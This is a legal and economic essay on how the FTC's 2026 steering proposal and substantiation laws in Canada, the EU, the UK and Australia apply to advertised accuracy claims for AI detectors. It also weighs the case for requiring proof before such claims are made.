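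The proposal does not treat hallucinations caused by technical limits as deceptive in themselves, but misstating how often they happen could be. The proposal would therefore not change the position of a company that advertised a hallucination rate it could not support.

A steering case differs from a substantiation case. Suppose two chatbots each get 5 percent of history questions wrong, one because its training was limited and the other because its developer secretly told it to soften unwelcome facts. Only the second would violate the proposed policy. But if both companies had advertised a 1 percent error rate without testing it, both would have made unsupported claims. The steering case would depend on training instructions and internal documents, while a case about the 1 percent claim would depend on test results.

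Sellers of hiring software could be affected first. The FTC says Colorado's AI law, revised in May 2026, may make developers liable when customers' use of their products produces discriminatory outcomes. A developer might respond by adjusting applicants' scores to narrow the gaps between groups. Doing so without disclosing it could lead to accusations of deception, whereas a developer that advertised the adjustment would have a good argument that employers knew about it. Arnold & Porter adds that the disclosure may also have to reach people subject to the system, such as the customer's employees.

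The FTC's proposed policy on deceptive steering might cover how a company sets its detector's threshold. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the FTC's concern with steering toward "unexpected objectives", which is broader than ideology. A company that sets a high threshold to protect honest writers accepts more misses, and perhaps lower overall accuracy, for the sake of another goal. Nothing suggests that the agency has thresholds in mind, and a seller can remove the doubt by publishing its false-positive and miss rates.

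### Objections and status

Critics say the FTC has no neutral baseline for detecting distortion. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF's *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026) explains that developers make a language model useful through further training, often guided by people's preferences among possible answers. Every usable chatbot therefore reflects its developer's choices. The three groups accept that accuracy has a clear meaning for a classifier tested on labeled data, as in medical diagnosis. Most detectors are classifiers of that kind, so the objection barely weakens the case for policing their advertised error rates. ZwillGen's *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026) also argues that the FTC misunderstands how companies build AI systems and what "accurate" means.

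Another objection, from Fentonmiller (2026) in *The FTC's National Nanny Returns*, is that the proposal does not identify "a single false advertisement or deceived consumer". Free Press (2026), an advocacy group, points out that the FTC must still prove a material misrepresentation, and that its earlier AI cases involved deceptive claims about the products. That requirement seems to me the right basis for challenging the proposal. If a company promises neutral answers but its training instructions contradict that promise, the FTC can prove the contradiction. If the company has promised nothing so definite, the FTC must infer a promise from the general idea that AI is supposed to be useful, which is a much weaker basis for a case than a printed claim of "98 percent".

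Opposition to the FTC's proposed policy statement on AI accuracy crosses the usual political lines. In *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026), R Street Institute shares the agency's worry about conflicting state AI laws but opposes using Section 5 for "algorithmic speech policing". In *AI Policy Statement, Matter No. P264200* (2026), the Lawyers’ Committee for Civil Rights Under Law and eight other organizations ask the FTC to withdraw the proposal. Public Knowledge and its partners warn that a later administration could use the same power against a model's answers about climate science or vaccines. They also argue that the policy would violate the First Amendment by making the government a judge of truth. Arnold & Porter expects the FTC to reply that it is targeting misleading commercial statements and leaving editorial judgment alone.

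In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission’s Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) argues that people who rely on AI for important decisions should know if its designers gave it materially different aims from those they would expect. He says parts of the proposal rest on established law, but others depart significantly from the FTC's usual analysis.

Ferguson, now the FTC's chairman, warned in the IntelliVision case against letting the agency settle a philosophical dispute about the meaning of "bias". He avoided the problem there because the company had used the word in its own advertising. That reasoning is harder to apply to the new proposal, which would attribute a promise of accuracy and objectivity to companies across the industry.

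The claim that federal law overrides Colorado's is also open to doubt. The FTC (2026) says a state law gives way to the extent that it conflicts with federal regulation. But the proposal lets companies avoid deception by disclosure, so a company that can obey Colorado's law while telling users what it has done may face no conflict. The agency could answer that some adjustments are too complicated to disclose properly, or that the state law still obstructs the purpose of the federal one, and a court would have to decide.

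The public comment period closed on July 31, 2026, and the FTC appears to have neither adopted nor withdrawn the proposal by early December. Even a final version would have limited force, because a policy statement is normally the least binding kind of agency guidance, as BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive* (2026) notes. The FTC would still have to prove deception in each case it brought.

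## Who must prove a performance claim in Canada, Europe, the UK and Australia

Suppose a company sells a deepfake detector to banks, also offers the public a phone app, and describes the detector on its website as "99 percent accurate". Its only evidence is an internal test on 1,000 clean video clips, in which the detector made ten mistakes. Under Canadian law and the British advertising code, the company should have its evidence before it publishes the claim. EU and Australian law mostly let a regulator ask for it later. None of them rules out internal tests as such, so the dispute would be about what a test on those 1,000 clips can show.

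### Canada's "adequate and proper test"

Section 74.01 of Canada's *Competition Act* (1985) requires public statements about a product's performance, efficacy or length of life to be based on an "adequate and proper test". The burden of proof "lies on the person making the representation". If a company claims that its detector is 99% accurate, it must show that its test met this standard, and the Competition Bureau, which enforces the Act, doesn't have to show that the detector makes more than one mistake in 100. In the United States, the FTC has to show that a seller's evidence was inadequate.

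Canada's testing requirement is older than its American counterpart. The Competition Bureau's *The Deceptive Marketing Practices Digest Volume 2* (2016) traces it to a royal commission that reported in 1935. Businesses had told the commission that dishonest rivals either drove them out of the market or forced them to make similar claims. Parliament added the requirement to the Criminal Code that year and made it a civil rule in 1999, with almost the same wording.

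The leading decision on what counts as a proper test involved Imperial Brush, which claimed on the labels of four stove and fireplace products that they would, among other things, reduce creosote deposits and help prevent chimney fires. The Competition Tribunal's *Decision Summaries CT-2006-010* (2008) lists the factors that Justice Phelan used to judge the company's tests. Sellers, including small ones, must test the claim as an ordinary person would understand it, and the test must reflect the risk that the product is meant to reduce. It must also control for outside influences and, where possible, use more than one independent sample. The result need not be certain, but it must show that the product itself causes the effect.

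Imperial Brush failed, and the Tribunal ordered it to pay a $25,000 penalty and $40,000 in costs. The company had also argued that the testing rule violated its freedom of expression. The Tribunal agreed that the rule limited that freedom but found the limit justified.

The detector company would have trouble with several of these factors. Its clips were clean, while a bank's customers call on bad connections, and 1,000 clips from one collection may amount to a single sample. The Competition Bureau gives the example of a company that tested its heat pump only in Southern Ontario, where winters are mild, and then advertised the energy savings without limiting the claim to that region. A detector tested on studio-quality video has much the same problem. But the company doesn't need a study fit for a scholarly journal. The Competition Bureau reads the cases as setting a standard that varies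 with the claim. The standard was higher for Imperial Brush because its claims concerned fire safety, and it would probably be less strict for bank fraud.

### True but untested

Rogers, a large telecommunications company, advertised that its Chatr mobile service had "fewer dropped calls" than two new competitors in several cities, but it had not adequately tested all of those comparisons beforehand. York University's *Canada (Commissioner of Competition) v Chatr Wireless Inc* (2014) explains that a Canadian court did not find the ads false, because tests run after the claims appeared supported them, but still found that Rogers had breached the testing rule.

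Rogers had more cell towers and better indoor reception, and it argued that this technology was bound to drop fewer calls. The court answered that Rogers could have tested the claim and chose not to. A detector company would get the same answer if it argued that its software must be more accurate than a rival's because it was trained on ten times as many videos.

But the penalty was small for a company of Rogers' size. The Commissioner of Competition, who heads the Bureau, asked for $5 million to $7 million, and in 2014 the court ordered $500,000. The court gave weight to the later tests and held that a penalty under the Act is meant to secure compliance and may not be used as punishment. It also declined to prohibit Rogers from similar conduct.

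The possible penalties are now larger. According to the Competition Bureau, the maximum for a company's first violation is $10 million or three times the benefit from the deception, whichever is greater. If the detector company had gained $4 million from its ad, the maximum would be $12 million. If the benefit cannot reasonably be determined, the maximum is $10 million or 3 percent of the company's worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

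Since June 2025, private parties have also been able to bring deceptive-marketing cases if the Tribunal agrees that the case is in the public interest. A rival could use such a case to make the detector company prove its test was adequate, which a rival usually can't do in an American court. A person the detector wrongly flagged could also ask for permission to bring a case, though nobody seems to have tried.

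Business buyers benefit from the testing rule because it applies to claims made "to the public", and a website is public whoever reads it. It is less clear whether the rule covers a figure that a salesperson gives one bank in a private meeting.

No Canadian court or tribunal appears to have ruled on a detector's accuracy or any other AI performance claim in 2025 or 2026. According to the Canadian Marketing Association's *CMA AI Playbook*, the Bureau has said it treats claims about AI abilities like any others, so the chimney and telephone cases would be the precedents.

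### Evidence on request in the European Union

The EU's main law on deceptive selling is the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005. Article 12 requires member states to let their courts or regulators demand evidence that a trader's factual claim is accurate, if this seems appropriate after weighing the legitimate interests of everyone involved. The court or regulator can treat the claim as inaccurate if the trader provides too little evidence or none. The directive does not impose a general duty on traders to test claims before making them.

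Suppose a national regulator asks about the phone app, and the company submits its engineers' report. The regulator could decide that tests on clean clips are weak evidence of how the app performs on the compressed videos people receive on their phones. It could then treat "99 percent accurate" as false without testing the app. The company might reasonably ask the regulator to keep the test clips confidential, since publishing them could help people make fakes that the app misses.

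Article 12 doesn't set a date by which the evidence must exist. As worded, it could allow the company to defend its claim with a better test run after the ad appeared, a defence that would fail in Canada. A regulator might reply that advertising an untested figure falls short of the "professional diligence" the directive requires of traders, but that argument is less direct than applying a testing rule.

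The directive protects consumers, so it covers the app but not the sale to banks. Businesses must rely on a separate 2006 directive on misleading and comparative advertising, which requires the same two evidence powers. Some countries go further. Italy's rules on unfair commercial practices, for instance, also protect very small businesses.

No EU or national court appears to have ruled on a detector's advertised accuracy in 2025 or 2026. In the nearest case, Italy's competition authority began investigating in June 2025 whether the Chinese company DeepSeek had warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. It closed the case in January 2026 after DeepSeek promised better warnings. Because the case concerned warnings, it did not settle how much evidence a company needs to support an accuracy figure.

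### Which detectors must declare their accuracy

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act also requires the instructions for a system to declare its level of accuracy and the metrics used, but only if the Act classes the system as high-risk. The company would then have to say what its "99 percent" measures. The duty does not cover the banner on the website, although a banner that contradicted the instructions would be hard to defend.

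Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that the EU AI Act covers anyone who puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever they are based.

Stand-alone high-risk systems are those whose uses are listed in Annex III of the Act. The table applies that list to the kinds of tools that companies sell as detectors or screening software.

| Tool | High-risk under Annex III? | Reason |
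|---|---|---|
| Face recognition that picks people out of a crowd | Yes | The list includes remote biometric identification |
| Face recognition that only confirms a claimed identity | No | The list excludes verification |
| Software that filters job applications | Usually | The list includes recruitment |
| Software that watches for cheating during exams | Usually | The list includes monitoring students during tests |
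| AI-text detector for homework | Unclear | Homework may not be a "test", but a flag may affect a grade |
| Deepfake detector that police use to assess evidence | Probably | The list includes evaluating the reliability of evidence |
| Deepfake detector for a bank or newsroom | Probably not | No listed use clearly fits |
| Weapon scanner or hallucination checker | Not as such | The list names neither |

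The company in the example would therefore probably not have to give its bank customers an accuracy declaration, but it might have to provide one for a version it sold to the police. The European Commission's 2021 proposal had listed deepfake detection by police as a separate high-risk use. The final Act dropped that entry and kept the broader entry on evidence.

Even a listed tool may not count as high-risk if it poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), written for consultation, give examples of systems that are high-risk and systems that are not, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank.

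None of these accuracy duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, they will apply from December 2, 2027 to the Annex III systems and from August 2, 2028 to AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates.

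Since December 2, 2026, companies whose generators were on the market before August 2026 have had to mark AI-made images, audio, video and text, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. This should give watermark detectors more to find, but it doesn't require detector sellers to publish error rates.

### The UK's advertising code and consumer law

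British advertisers answer first to a system funded by their industry. The Committee of Advertising Practice (CAP) writes the code for non-broadcast ads, and the Advertising Standards Authority (ASA) rules on complaints. Under rule 3.7, advertisers must hold documentary evidence for objective claims before publishing them, and the ASA may treat a claim as misleading if the evidence is inadequate. The ASA's remit has included companies' own websites since 2011, so it covers the detector's web page.

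The code also protects business buyers, who are the target of much AI advertising. For *‘AI’ as a Marketing Term* (2024), the ASA collected about 16,000 ads that mentioned AI and found that 68 percent were for business products. One ad promised "the predictive power to stop adversarial AI attacks in real time". This is effectively a detection claim, and the advertiser would need evidence for it.

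In *Regulating the Illusion of Intelligence in Ads*, the ASA says that an ad for an app that works out a meal's nutritional content from a photograph could be misleading if the seller had no evidence of the AI's accuracy. The ASA adds that it regulates ads and does not regulate what the product does. Someone wrongly flagged by an AI detector could therefore complain to the ASA about an ad that called the detector "99 percent accurate", but not about being flagged.

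The ASA appears to have published no ruling on a detector's accuracy in 2025 or 2026. It has ruled against an ad for an AI product that made medical claims without authorization and discouraged essential treatment. In March 2026 it also upheld complaints about WiggyDog, a toy sold as an AI robotic dog. The toy's video showed what seemed to be real or AI-generated puppies, and the law firm Wiggin reports that the company gave the ASA no evidence that the toy looked and behaved like a real dog. The ruling depended on this lack of evidence, as a case against the detector company might.

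Enforcement is the weak point of the British code. The ASA can tell a company not to repeat an ad but cannot fine it, and the High Court held in December 2026 that CAP had no lawful power to judge ads itself and have them removed. CAP had reported the best-performing Facebook ad of Tax Returned, a tax-refund company, to Meta without warning, and Meta rejected it. CAP later conceded that the ad had never broken the code. *Advertising body CAP acted without lawful authority, High Court rules* (Young, 2026), the source for this account, relies largely on a statement for Tax Returned, which won the case.

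That seems right to me on the facts reported, since a rule about holding evidence does little for an honest advertiser if nobody asks to see the evidence. As Young describes it, the judgment was about CAP's powers and did not change the evidence rule.

In the UK, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), a government body, can fine companies for misleading consumers. Since April 2025, the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 has allowed it to decide for itself that a company broke consumer law and to fine the company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover. Before that, it had to go to court. The CMA can demand the company's documents, but it must still establish that the practice was unfair, for instance because a "99 percent" claim misled people who bought the app. The Act does not generally require companies to test a claim before making it. A bank misled by such a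 claim would have to rely on other law, chiefly regulations from 2008 that ban misleading advertising to businesses.

### Australia's substantiation notices

Australian law requires a company to show what support it has for a claim, but does not require that support to be adequate. Under section 219 of the Australian Consumer Law, a regulator such as the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC) can send a *substantiation notice* to anyone who has made a claim promoting goods or services. The company normally has 21 days to hand over information or documents that could support the claim. Ignoring the notice or answering it with false information is itself an offense.

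The detector company could comply with the notice by sending its engineers' report, even if the evidence in it was weak. If the ACCC then thought the figure was wrong, it would have to prove in court that the claim was false or misleading. The notice mainly lets the regulator see what evidence the company has before starting an expensive investigation.

The burden is different for predictions. If the company advertised that its detector "will catch 99 percent of next year's fakes", the law would presume that it had no reasonable grounds for the claim unless it produced evidence of such grounds. A seller of detection tools can easily make this kind of claim without meaning to, because buyers care about the fakes they have yet to receive.

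The general ban on misleading conduct covers anything done "in trade or commerce", so it protects banks as much as app users. People other than the buyer may also have a remedy. In *Janssen-Cilag v Pfizer* (1992), the Federal Court of Australia accepted that a company could recover losses caused by other people's reliance on a misleading statement. A customer whose account a bank froze because it trusted the 99 percent figure could try a similar argument, though it would be hard to prove that the ad caused the loss.

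Australia too appears to have no ruling on a detector's accuracy. The ACCC sued Microsoft in October 2025 over subscriptions that included its AI assistant, Copilot, but the case was about whether customers knew they could keep a cheaper plan without it. How well Copilot worked was not in dispute.

### The same ad under each law

| Law | When evidence must exist | Who has to prove the point | Business buyers |
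|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, Competition Act | Before the claim | The company, that its test was adequate | Covered if the claim is public |
| EU, advertising directives | When a court or regulator asks | The company, once asked | Covered by the 2006 directive |
| UK, advertising code | Before the ad appears | The company | Covered |
| UK, 2024 Act | No fixed time | The CMA, that the practice was unfair | Not covered |
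| Australia, Consumer Law | No fixed time, but the company must answer a notice | The regulator, that the claim was misleading | Covered |

If the company's claim proved true, the outcome would depend on when the evidence was obtained. Suppose an independent laboratory tests the detector on realistic calls six months after the ad appears and finds that it is right 99 percent of the time. The company would probably have a good defence in the EU and Australia. In Canada it could still owe a penalty, probably a reduced one, for the six months before the test. In the UK, the ASA could still object that the company published the figure before it had the evidence.

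If the laboratory found 80 percent instead, authorities in all four places could act, and the differences in financial penalties would matter more. The ASA, despite its strict evidence rule, could only have the ad withdrawn. The CMA could fine the company for misleading people who bought the app, and Canadian or Australian courts could impose penalties in the millions.

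## Arguments for and against requiring proof in advance

US and Canadian law require companies to have evidence for a performance figure before they advertise it. The argument for this requirement is that the people who use a detector, or are subject to its results, can learn little about it for themselves. Most objections concern cost, and some of them are better arguments for limiting how much proof is required than for requiring none.

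### Why the seller should test first

*The Economics of Credence Goods*, by Dulleck and Kerschbamer, notes that shoppers can judge clothes by looking at them and wine by drinking it. It uses the term *credence goods*, which Darby and Karni (1973) introduced in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, for products whose quality buyers often cannot judge even after using them. A text detector is close to being a credence good. Honest and dishonest students may both deny using AI, so the teacher often never learns whether a flag was right. An AI essay that the detector missed looks like any other essay it cleared.

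Experience is even less informative when error rates are low. When products differ only in a low rate of defects, few buyers get a defective one, and those who do cannot easily tell whether the fault is common, as FTC economist Pauline Ippolito explains in the agency's volume of research papers, *Consumer Protection Conference* (1984). A teacher who checks 100 honest essays in a term has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one false flag if the detector's false-positive rate is 1 percent, and about a 10 percent chance if it is 0.1 percent. A term of use would not reliably distinguish the two detectors, even if the teacher knew which flags were false.

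*Information Remedies for Consumer Protection* (Beales, Craswell and Salop, 1980) explains why markets supply too little of the information buyers could get by paying someone else to test a product. This information is expensive to produce but cheap to pass on, so whoever pays for it cannot charge everyone who benefits. If a thorough test costs $20,000, a school district that pays $5,600 a year for its detector will not buy one. Five hundred such districts could share the cost at $40 each, but each would do better to let the others pay. The seller can pay for the test once and spread the cost over all its customers.

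Without a duty to test, careful sellers may lose business. If one company advertises a measured accuracy of 94 percent and a rival invents a figure of 98 percent, a buyer who cannot check will prefer the rival. The honest company then has to accept lower sales or exaggerate too. When the FTC announced the Workado settlement, Chris Mufarrige similarly said that misleading AI claims make it harder for "legitimate providers" to reach consumers.

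Competition alone may not solve this problem. In *Competitive Equilibrium Fraud in Markets for Credence-Goods*, Chiu and Karni (2020) show that their model of a credence-goods market has no equilibrium without fraud. But they assume that customers cannot judge which service they need, either before or after buying it. Buyers of an AI detector can at least test it on essays of known authorship, so the result applies only loosely to detectors.

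Protecting people whom a detector wrongly flags is another reason to require proof in advance, but a limited one. When a school uses a detector, a false accusation harms the student more than the school, so even a well-informed school may tolerate too many. Requiring proof makes advertised figures more reliable, but it doesn't make a company advertise its false-positive rate, which is the figure that matters to the student. A seller that truthfully advertises only its detection rate may never have to measure its false-positive rate, unless buyers would take the ad to cover false alarms too.

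### Testing costs and vague claims

A fixed testing cost is a larger burden for small companies. A $20,000 test costs $20 per customer for a company with 1,000 customers and $400 per customer for one with 50. In the FTC volume, Richard Higgins and Fred McChesney argue that the agency's substantiation program therefore moved wealth from small advertisers to large ones. They found that from April 1970, when the FTC announced its case against Pfizer, to July 1972, shares in 54 leading advertisers gained about 0.9 percentage points a month more than expected from the stock market's overall movement.

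In a comment on their paper, Pablo Spiller replied that much else happened in those 28 months. For instance, a ban on televised cigarette advertising may have made airtime cheaper for other advertisers. He also argued that the program could help newcomers, because buyers have more reason to believe an unknown company if the law punishes unsupported claims. Howard Beales, then at the FTC, pointed out that a fixed cost favors large companies whether or not the rule imposing it is worth having. Another paper in the volume found little effect on advertising agencies. The evidence therefore does not show that the duty harmed small firms overall.

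For detectors, the cost of proof depends on what the company claims. A company that makes no objective claim about performance needs no test, and one that claims a false-positive rate "under 1 percent" may need to test as few as 300 human-written essays. Workado could have truthfully advertised about 98 percent accuracy on research abstracts without paying for a test, because the students who built its model had already published that result. Few marketers would have subscribed on that basis, but only because accuracy on research abstracts is weak evidence of accuracy on marketing copy.

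A more serious drawback is that companies may stop giving figures. Beales, Craswell and Salop warn that sellers can avoid the expense of proof by switching to subjective claims, if these sell the product equally well. Preston describes how advertisers made a similar shift in the past, from staged demonstrations to mentions of tests, and then to claims that only implied a test. A detector company might replace "94 percent accurate" with "trusted by educators". If the figure was roughly right, buyers would lose useful information.

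An argument by the economist Sanford Grossman, which Richard Kihlstrom summarizes in the same conference volume, supports the opposite conclusion. Sellers of good products will want to publish what they know if the law punishes lies, buyers can detect lies cheaply, and disclosure costs little. For example, if three companies sell detectors with false-positive rates of 0.1, 1 and 5 percent and none publishes its rate, a buyer might expect the average, about 2 percent, from each. The company with the lowest rate gains by publishing it. Buyers then expect 3 percent from the other two, so the second company publishes as well, and buyers can infer that the third has the highest rate.

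Grossman's argument works only if buyers treat a seller's silence as a bad sign. A purchasing officer who asks every bidder for its error rates will notice a missing answer, but a teacher using a free website probably won't. Lies about detectors are also expensive to expose, so the threat of punishment is weaker than the argument requires.

### Changing software and missing methods

Companies can reasonably complain that AI models change faster than anyone can test detectors. But a seller can still state its test date, software version and the models covered, and fast change makes these details more important. Nakajima and Mizuno's detector trained on GPT-4 caught almost nothing from GPT-5 onward, so an undated score for such a detector would have badly misled a buyer.

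People may not notice such qualifications. Beales (2014), in *The FTC at 100*, cites a survey the FTC used when it warned window manufacturers about claims of energy savings. Between 22 and 28 percent of respondents thought all or almost all customers would save 47 percent. It made little difference whether the ad said "save 47 percent" or "save up to 47 percent", or also gave the average saving. Beales adds that 20 to 30 percent of people misunderstand some part of almost any short message. Since the FTC can hold an advertiser to a meaning that a significant minority takes from an ad, qualifying a claim carefully might not reduce the advertiser's risk.

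Beales wants the FTC to rely on surveys and to act only when the share of people who misread an ad exceeds the share who would misread any ad. That would sensibly protect a detector company that had described its test honestly. But his survey respondents got $5 to look briefly at an ad. A district about to spend $550,000 should read more carefully, and a seller would have little excuse for leaving out the qualifications.

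Some tools have no accepted test method. Pieces Technologies, for example, said no industry-wide scale existed for hallucinations in hospital summaries. Without an accepted method, a seller might conclude that any reasonable one is enough, while a regulator might conclude that none can support a numerical claim.

In *In Defense of the Pfizer Factors*, Beales, Muris and Pitofsky (2012) propose weighing the harm of wrongly allowing a false claim against the harm of wrongly prohibiting a true one. Their example is Kellogg's 1984 advertising for All-Bran, which linked high-fiber diets to a lower risk of cancer. The evidence came largely from studies of population health, with few clinical trials. The FTC defended the ads because, according to Beales (2014), shoppers misled by a false claim would have given up a tastier cereal or paid slightly more, while suppressing a true claim would have deprived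 them of important health information.

The same comparison favors stricter proof for a tool that can get a student expelled or put a false diagnosis in a patient's record. Under a stricter rule, Pieces could still have reported how many summaries its doctors reviewed, which errors they counted as severe and how many they found. The lack of a standard is a good reason to prohibit a bare figure that buyers would take for an accepted measure, but not an accurate description of the company's own work.

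Beales (2014) also shows how a demand for repeated tests can backfire. In his example, a test has a 5 percent chance of supporting a false claim and an 80 percent chance of supporting a true one. If the company must pass two independent tests, those chances fall to 0.25 percent and 64 percent. His figures allow a rough calculation of when the second test is worthwhile. If a share $q$ of the claims companies want to make are true, the second test prevents more harm than it causes only if

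$$\frac{\text{harm from allowing a false claim}}{\text{harm from blocking a true claim}} > \frac{(0.80-0.64)\,q}{(0.05-0.0025)(1-q)} \approx 3.4\,\frac{q}{1-q}$$

When half of the claims are true, requiring a second test is worthwhile only if a false claim does at least 3.4 times as much harm as the loss of a true one. This assumes that each test supports a true claim 80 percent of the time, a figure that reflects the expense of recruiting people for clinical trials. A software company can often add test items cheaply. If it makes each test large enough to support a true claim 99 percent of the time, the ratio falls to about 0.2. Beales's argument is therefore much weaker against a second test of a detector than against a second trial of pomegranate juice, although the second test still costs money.

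### Buyers who can run their own tests

A large bank can test a deepfake detector on its own recordings, and it eventually learns of some misses when customers report stolen money. If every buyer could check a detector in these ways, requiring proof in advance would add little.

Hospitals and schools can check some claims but not others. Doctors can compare a few hundred AI summaries with patients' records, which would show whether severe errors occur in 1 percent of summaries, but they could never review enough to verify Pieces' claim of "<1 per 100,000". A school could run essays written in class through a detector to learn something about false alarms. It would have more trouble producing AI essays like those its students submit, and few schools employ anyone whose job includes such testing.

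The Evolv settlement denied cancellation rights to schools that had run a pilot of 30 days or more, which made the pilot at least a partial substitute for the seller's proof. But a pilot shows how often bags of binders set off the scanner and very little about how often it misses knives. A buyer can therefore test a product and still depend on the seller for its miss rate, the figure that matters most.

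Informed buyers can protect uninformed ones. Beales, Craswell and Salop note that companies improve their products to win customers who know what to look for, which also helps those who don't. A credit union might benefit in this way from a large bank's trial, but this is less likely if the bank keeps its results private or the seller's contract forbids the bank to publish them.

### The free-speech objection

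Advertising has constitutional protection in the United States largely because it informs its audience. The Heritage Foundation's *Time to Reform FTC Advertising Regulation* quotes the Supreme Court's view that the free flow of commercial speech is "indispensable" to well-informed decisions. Kelley Drye's *Free Speech in the Fog of Scientific Uncertainty by Professor Jane Bambauer* (2017) presents Bambauer's argument that high standards of proof for health claims can silence speech while the science is still developing. She thinks regulators give too little weight to the harm of prohibiting a claim that may be true. The same concern applies to claims about AI detection, which is also a developing science.

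The FTC's *Building a Record on Advertising Meaning and Substantiation* (2002) says the agency has successfully challenged unsupported claims without conflict with the First Amendment. That was too confident as a prediction, since a court later rejected the agency's two-trial requirement for POM Wonderful, though it upheld a requirement of one trial.

Sayyed and Fentonmiller both criticize the FTC's 2026 proposal on steering AI answers, partly on free-speech grounds, but accept that the agency may act against unsupported performance figures. Sayyed writes that ordinary deception law applies when a company makes an express, falsifiable claim about its AI without substantiation. Fentonmiller contrasts the proposal with earlier cases he approves of, including the Workado order. The FTC can judge a detection rate by counting right and wrong answers, without adopting an official view of history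 or politics.

As a policy argument, the objection is strongest for a seller with respectable but incomplete evidence, though such a seller can usually publish what it has and describe the gaps. The duty also applies only to advertising, not to research. The students behind Workado's model published their good and bad results together, and the FTC's case relied on both. A seller with no evidence has a much weaker complaint, because an invented figure helps buyers only if it happens to be right.

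In *False advertising*, Wilson models rational buyers who respond to false claims and identifies conditions under which the best policy permits some of those claims. Rational buyers can partly protect themselves by discounting what they read. A student whose school has bought an AI detector lacks that protection, so a policy that is best for buyers and sellers may still be bad for her.

Others doubt that many of the claims the FTC challenges matter to consumers. In *Why Wonder Bread Lost No Dough*, Higgins and McChesney offer this as a possible reason that a company's share price does not fall when the FTC announces an investigation and a settlement at the same time. But it is hard to believe that claims about a detector's accuracy do not matter, since accuracy is the main thing buyers want to know. For detector companies, a stable share price could equally mean that settling costs too little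 to deter anyone.

### What other rules would have changed for Workado

Truth in Advertising's *2025 Deceptive Ad Trends* (2025) describes marketers who used Workado's detector to find sentences that sounded AI-written, which they then rewrote. These marketers needed to know how much AI text the detector missed, while a student needed to know how often it flagged human writing. The table compares what six rules would have done for the marketers and the student.

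| Rule | What Workado would have had to do | Marketer | Wrongly flagged student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof before a claim | Test on marketing copy, or narrow the claim | Protected from a false figure | Little direct help |
| Disclosure of both error rates | Publish rates for text like its customers' | Learns that it misses much AI text | Can cite the false-positive rate |
| Voluntary certification | Nothing, unless it wanted the seal | Helped only by noticing the missing seal | Helped only if the user required a seal |
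| Approval before sale | Pass an official test before launch | Might not have been able to buy it | Might not have faced it |
| Procurement tests | Nothing for most $49 subscriptions | Little help | Helped if her school ran a test |
| Liability for wrongful flags | Compensate people it harmed | No help | Compensated if she could prove her case |

Requiring companies to disclose both error rates would have helped the most people, but only if the rule specified which texts to test on. Otherwise Workado could have complied by publishing its excellent results on research abstracts. An official test set would prevent this, but companies would soon adjust their products to it. Beales, Craswell and Salop describe how food makers responded to official vitamin scores by adding synthetic vitamins, so a good score no longer meant that a food also had the trace nutrients found in natural sources of those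 vitamins.

The published information would also have to be simple. From 1971 the FTC ordered companies in selected industries to submit their evidence for public release. Higgins and McChesney report in the conference volume that consumers showed little interest, competitors brought few challenges, and the agency could not evaluate much of the material because it was too technical. In 1984 the FTC concluded that these industry-wide demands had "produced little or no law enforcement benefit" compared with individual investigations. Two error rates on every product page would be far easier to use than a file of test reports.

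Free-speech law also limits mandatory disclosure. Sayyed explains that the government may generally compel only factual and uncontroversial statements in advertising. Error rates on a specified test should qualify, but a warning that a detector is "unreliable" might not.

Certification would spare buyers the technical details. Higgins and McChesney propose a voluntary system in which advertisers could submit their evidence to the FTC and display its logo if they pass. Demand for the logo would show whether buyers value the agency's review. Ippolito cautions that buyers must be able to trust whoever does the certifying, and the disputed Evolv report shows why. Beales, Craswell and Salop also point out that if buyers see only the grade, a maker has no reason to improve a product once it has qualified for the top one.

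Approval before sale would have been the surest way to stop Workado, and it is the only one of these rules that could keep a bad detector off the market when its seller doesn't advertise. It would also delay useful tools, and a detector might need retraining for newer models by the time an agency finished its review. An official pass mark would also have to suit users with different needs. A detector that catches 50 percent of AI text might be worthless to a marketer but useful to a researcher who knows its error rates and wants to estimate how much AI text is on the web.

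Procurement tests work best for expensive products with a few large buyers, such as weapon scanners. A business buying a $49 subscription would not pay for such a test, and many people used Workado's tool for free.

The FTC's figures mainly showed missed AI text, a problem that liability for wrongful flags would not have addressed. A company that had to pay for false accusations would raise its detector's threshold, and the detector would then miss more AI text. That might be a good trade for students, but it would hurt marketers. A student would also have to prove that she wrote the essay and that the flag, not the teacher's own judgment, caused the harm. If sellers had to pay for every wrongful flag, schools might take less care over whom they accused, so schools should bear part of the cost.

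Disclosure and liability can work alongside a duty to have proof. Published error rates are useful only if someone makes sure that the tests behind them are sound, and a student suing over a false accusation would benefit from the test records the seller had to keep.

### Truthful advertising and punishment

A company can meet every advertising rule and still sell a detector that no school should use as its only proof of cheating. An accurate ad describes how the detector performs on many essays, but a disciplinary hearing concerns one student. For example, a company might accurately advertise that its detector catches 98 percent of AI essays and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of human ones. Under an old legal maxim, it is better for ten guilty people to go free than for one innocent person to suffer. A school that took this literally would punish a student only when the chance of guilt was above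 10 in 11, or about 91 percent.

A flag from this detector barely meets that standard at a school where AI writes one essay in 20. At a school where AI writes one in 100, the seller's ad is just as true, but about a third of the flags are wrong and the detector falls far short of the standard.

The advertised rate is also an average over many writers. If a student's style triggers the detector, it will tend to make the same error on her next essay. Independent evidence is more useful, such as saved drafts or a conversation in which she explains her argument and sources.

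The accused student also needs a chance to answer the accusation. If a teacher says that a paragraph matches a website, she can question the teacher and compare the two texts herself. A detector's score of 97 percent gives her nothing specific to dispute. Even a correct score would not show whether she had knowingly broken the school's rules.

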